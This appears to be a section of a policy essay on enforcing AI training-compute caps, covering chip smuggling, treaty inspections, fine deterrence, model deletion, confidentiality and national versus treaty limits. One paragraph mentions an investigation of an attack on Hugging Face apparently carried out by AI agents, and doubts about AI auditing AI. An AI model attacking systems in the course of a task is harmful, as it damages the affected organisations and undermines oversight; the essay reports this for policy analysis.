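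Undeclared chips are a problem even at a single site. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. They would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity data, satellite images and interviews with the people who build and repair data centers. Their treaty would also cancel contracts that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them could report it. But a government can choose loyal people and put the project on a military base, so a lack of tips would be weak evidence that no secret project exists.

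Military and intelligence agencies have their own large computers, and few would welcome foreign inspectors. The treaty allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less physical access. That may be the only way to get governments to sign, but it would weaken checks at some of the places where a secret run would be easiest to hide.

### Penalties

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares enforcing a compute limit to collecting taxes. Employers withhold tax from wages, so most people never get the chance to evade it, and audits find unpaid tax afterward. Chips that needed a license for a large run would work like withholding, while fines and the seizure of illegal chips would work like audits.

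A fine deters a company only if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by cheating. If an illegal model were worth $1 billion and the company had a one in four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 1% of what it would cost to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. That may be enough to make a company file a report, but it would do nothing to enforce a cap. Fines based on revenue are more of a threat to a large company, though not to a startup that has little revenue.

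Fines also can't undo a training run, so a government enforcing a cap would want the power to stop training immediately and make the company delete the model's parameters. There is some precedent for forced deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the company behind the photo app Ever delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Deletion works only if nobody has copied the model, so it has to happen quickly.

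MIRI's treaty would let the council enforce the limit against a country by demanding closer monitoring, calling for sanctions or requiring it to give up AI chips. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council's decisions would have to be unanimous, so neither the United States nor China could expect it to punish the other. If one of them violated the treaty, the real penalty would be that the other stopped complying or attacked its data centers.

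### Confidentiality

Anyone who checks a training run in detail will learn valuable secrets. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would see all the code and data for any run that needed approval. They could not take storage devices away, and the site would log what they looked at, but an expert can still remember a good idea. The treaty's technical body would also have to pass everything it received to both the American and the Chinese governments. If an American company had found a way to train models with a third of the compute, Chinese officials could learn of it, although the treaty is meant to keep such methods from spreading.

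Less intrusive checks reveal less about a company's work. A register discloses how many chips the company has, and a sensor that measures electric current can detect training without giving inspectors the code. A national regulator could accept a total from an auditor who had promised to keep the details secret. Rival governments would probably want more than an auditor's word, as they did when they disagreed about the size of nuclear tests.

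### What one country could do without a treaty

A national cap would avoid many of these problems. The United States could require records from the few companies able to do the largest runs, question their staff under oath and send inspectors to their American data centers. It could make cloud providers report large jobs by foreign customers. It could also ban the sale of a foreign model in the United States unless the developer proved it had kept to the limit. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that offer models in Europe.

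None of these measures would cover a model that a foreign company or government trained on its own chips and kept for its own use. Export controls can make those chips harder to get, but smuggling and domestic production weaken the controls. Ansari argues that governments also have limited time to build stronger controls into chips, because such controls depend on production remaining concentrated in a few companies, and China is investing heavily in its own chip production.

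A national limit would still have some effect abroad. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. This supports starting with a national limit before a treaty is ready, but Chinese companies might not slow down as much as American ones.

### Compared with checking detailed safety rules

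Verifying safety rules takes more judgment than verifying a cap, which takes a lot of searching and measuring. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of the work involved. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help analyze them and still had doubts about whether the AI's findings were right. This was one incident at a company that gave the investigators access. A regulator enforcing detailed rules would also have to decide whether a company's safety tests were good enough. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them.

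Regulators would still need to check compute under strict safety rules, because a company forbidden to run a powerful model without monitoring could do so on chips that the regulator doesn't know about. Lifland therefore thinks that nearly every proposal for slowing AI, including those based on safeguards, needs verified records of how companies use their compute. Rules about what AI may do after training can be even harder to check. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

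Lighter rules such as SB 53 are by far the easiest to enforce, because the state mostly checks whether a company has published its framework and reported its accidents. These rules require less of companies, and missing one violation is unlikely to be disastrous. A high national cap, at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, would probably be the next easiest. It would affect a handful of companies, and a regulator could start with chip records, cloud records and audits that need no new hardware. MIRI's worldwide limit of 10^24 FLOP would be the hardest, because inspectors would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips in countries that may not want them found.
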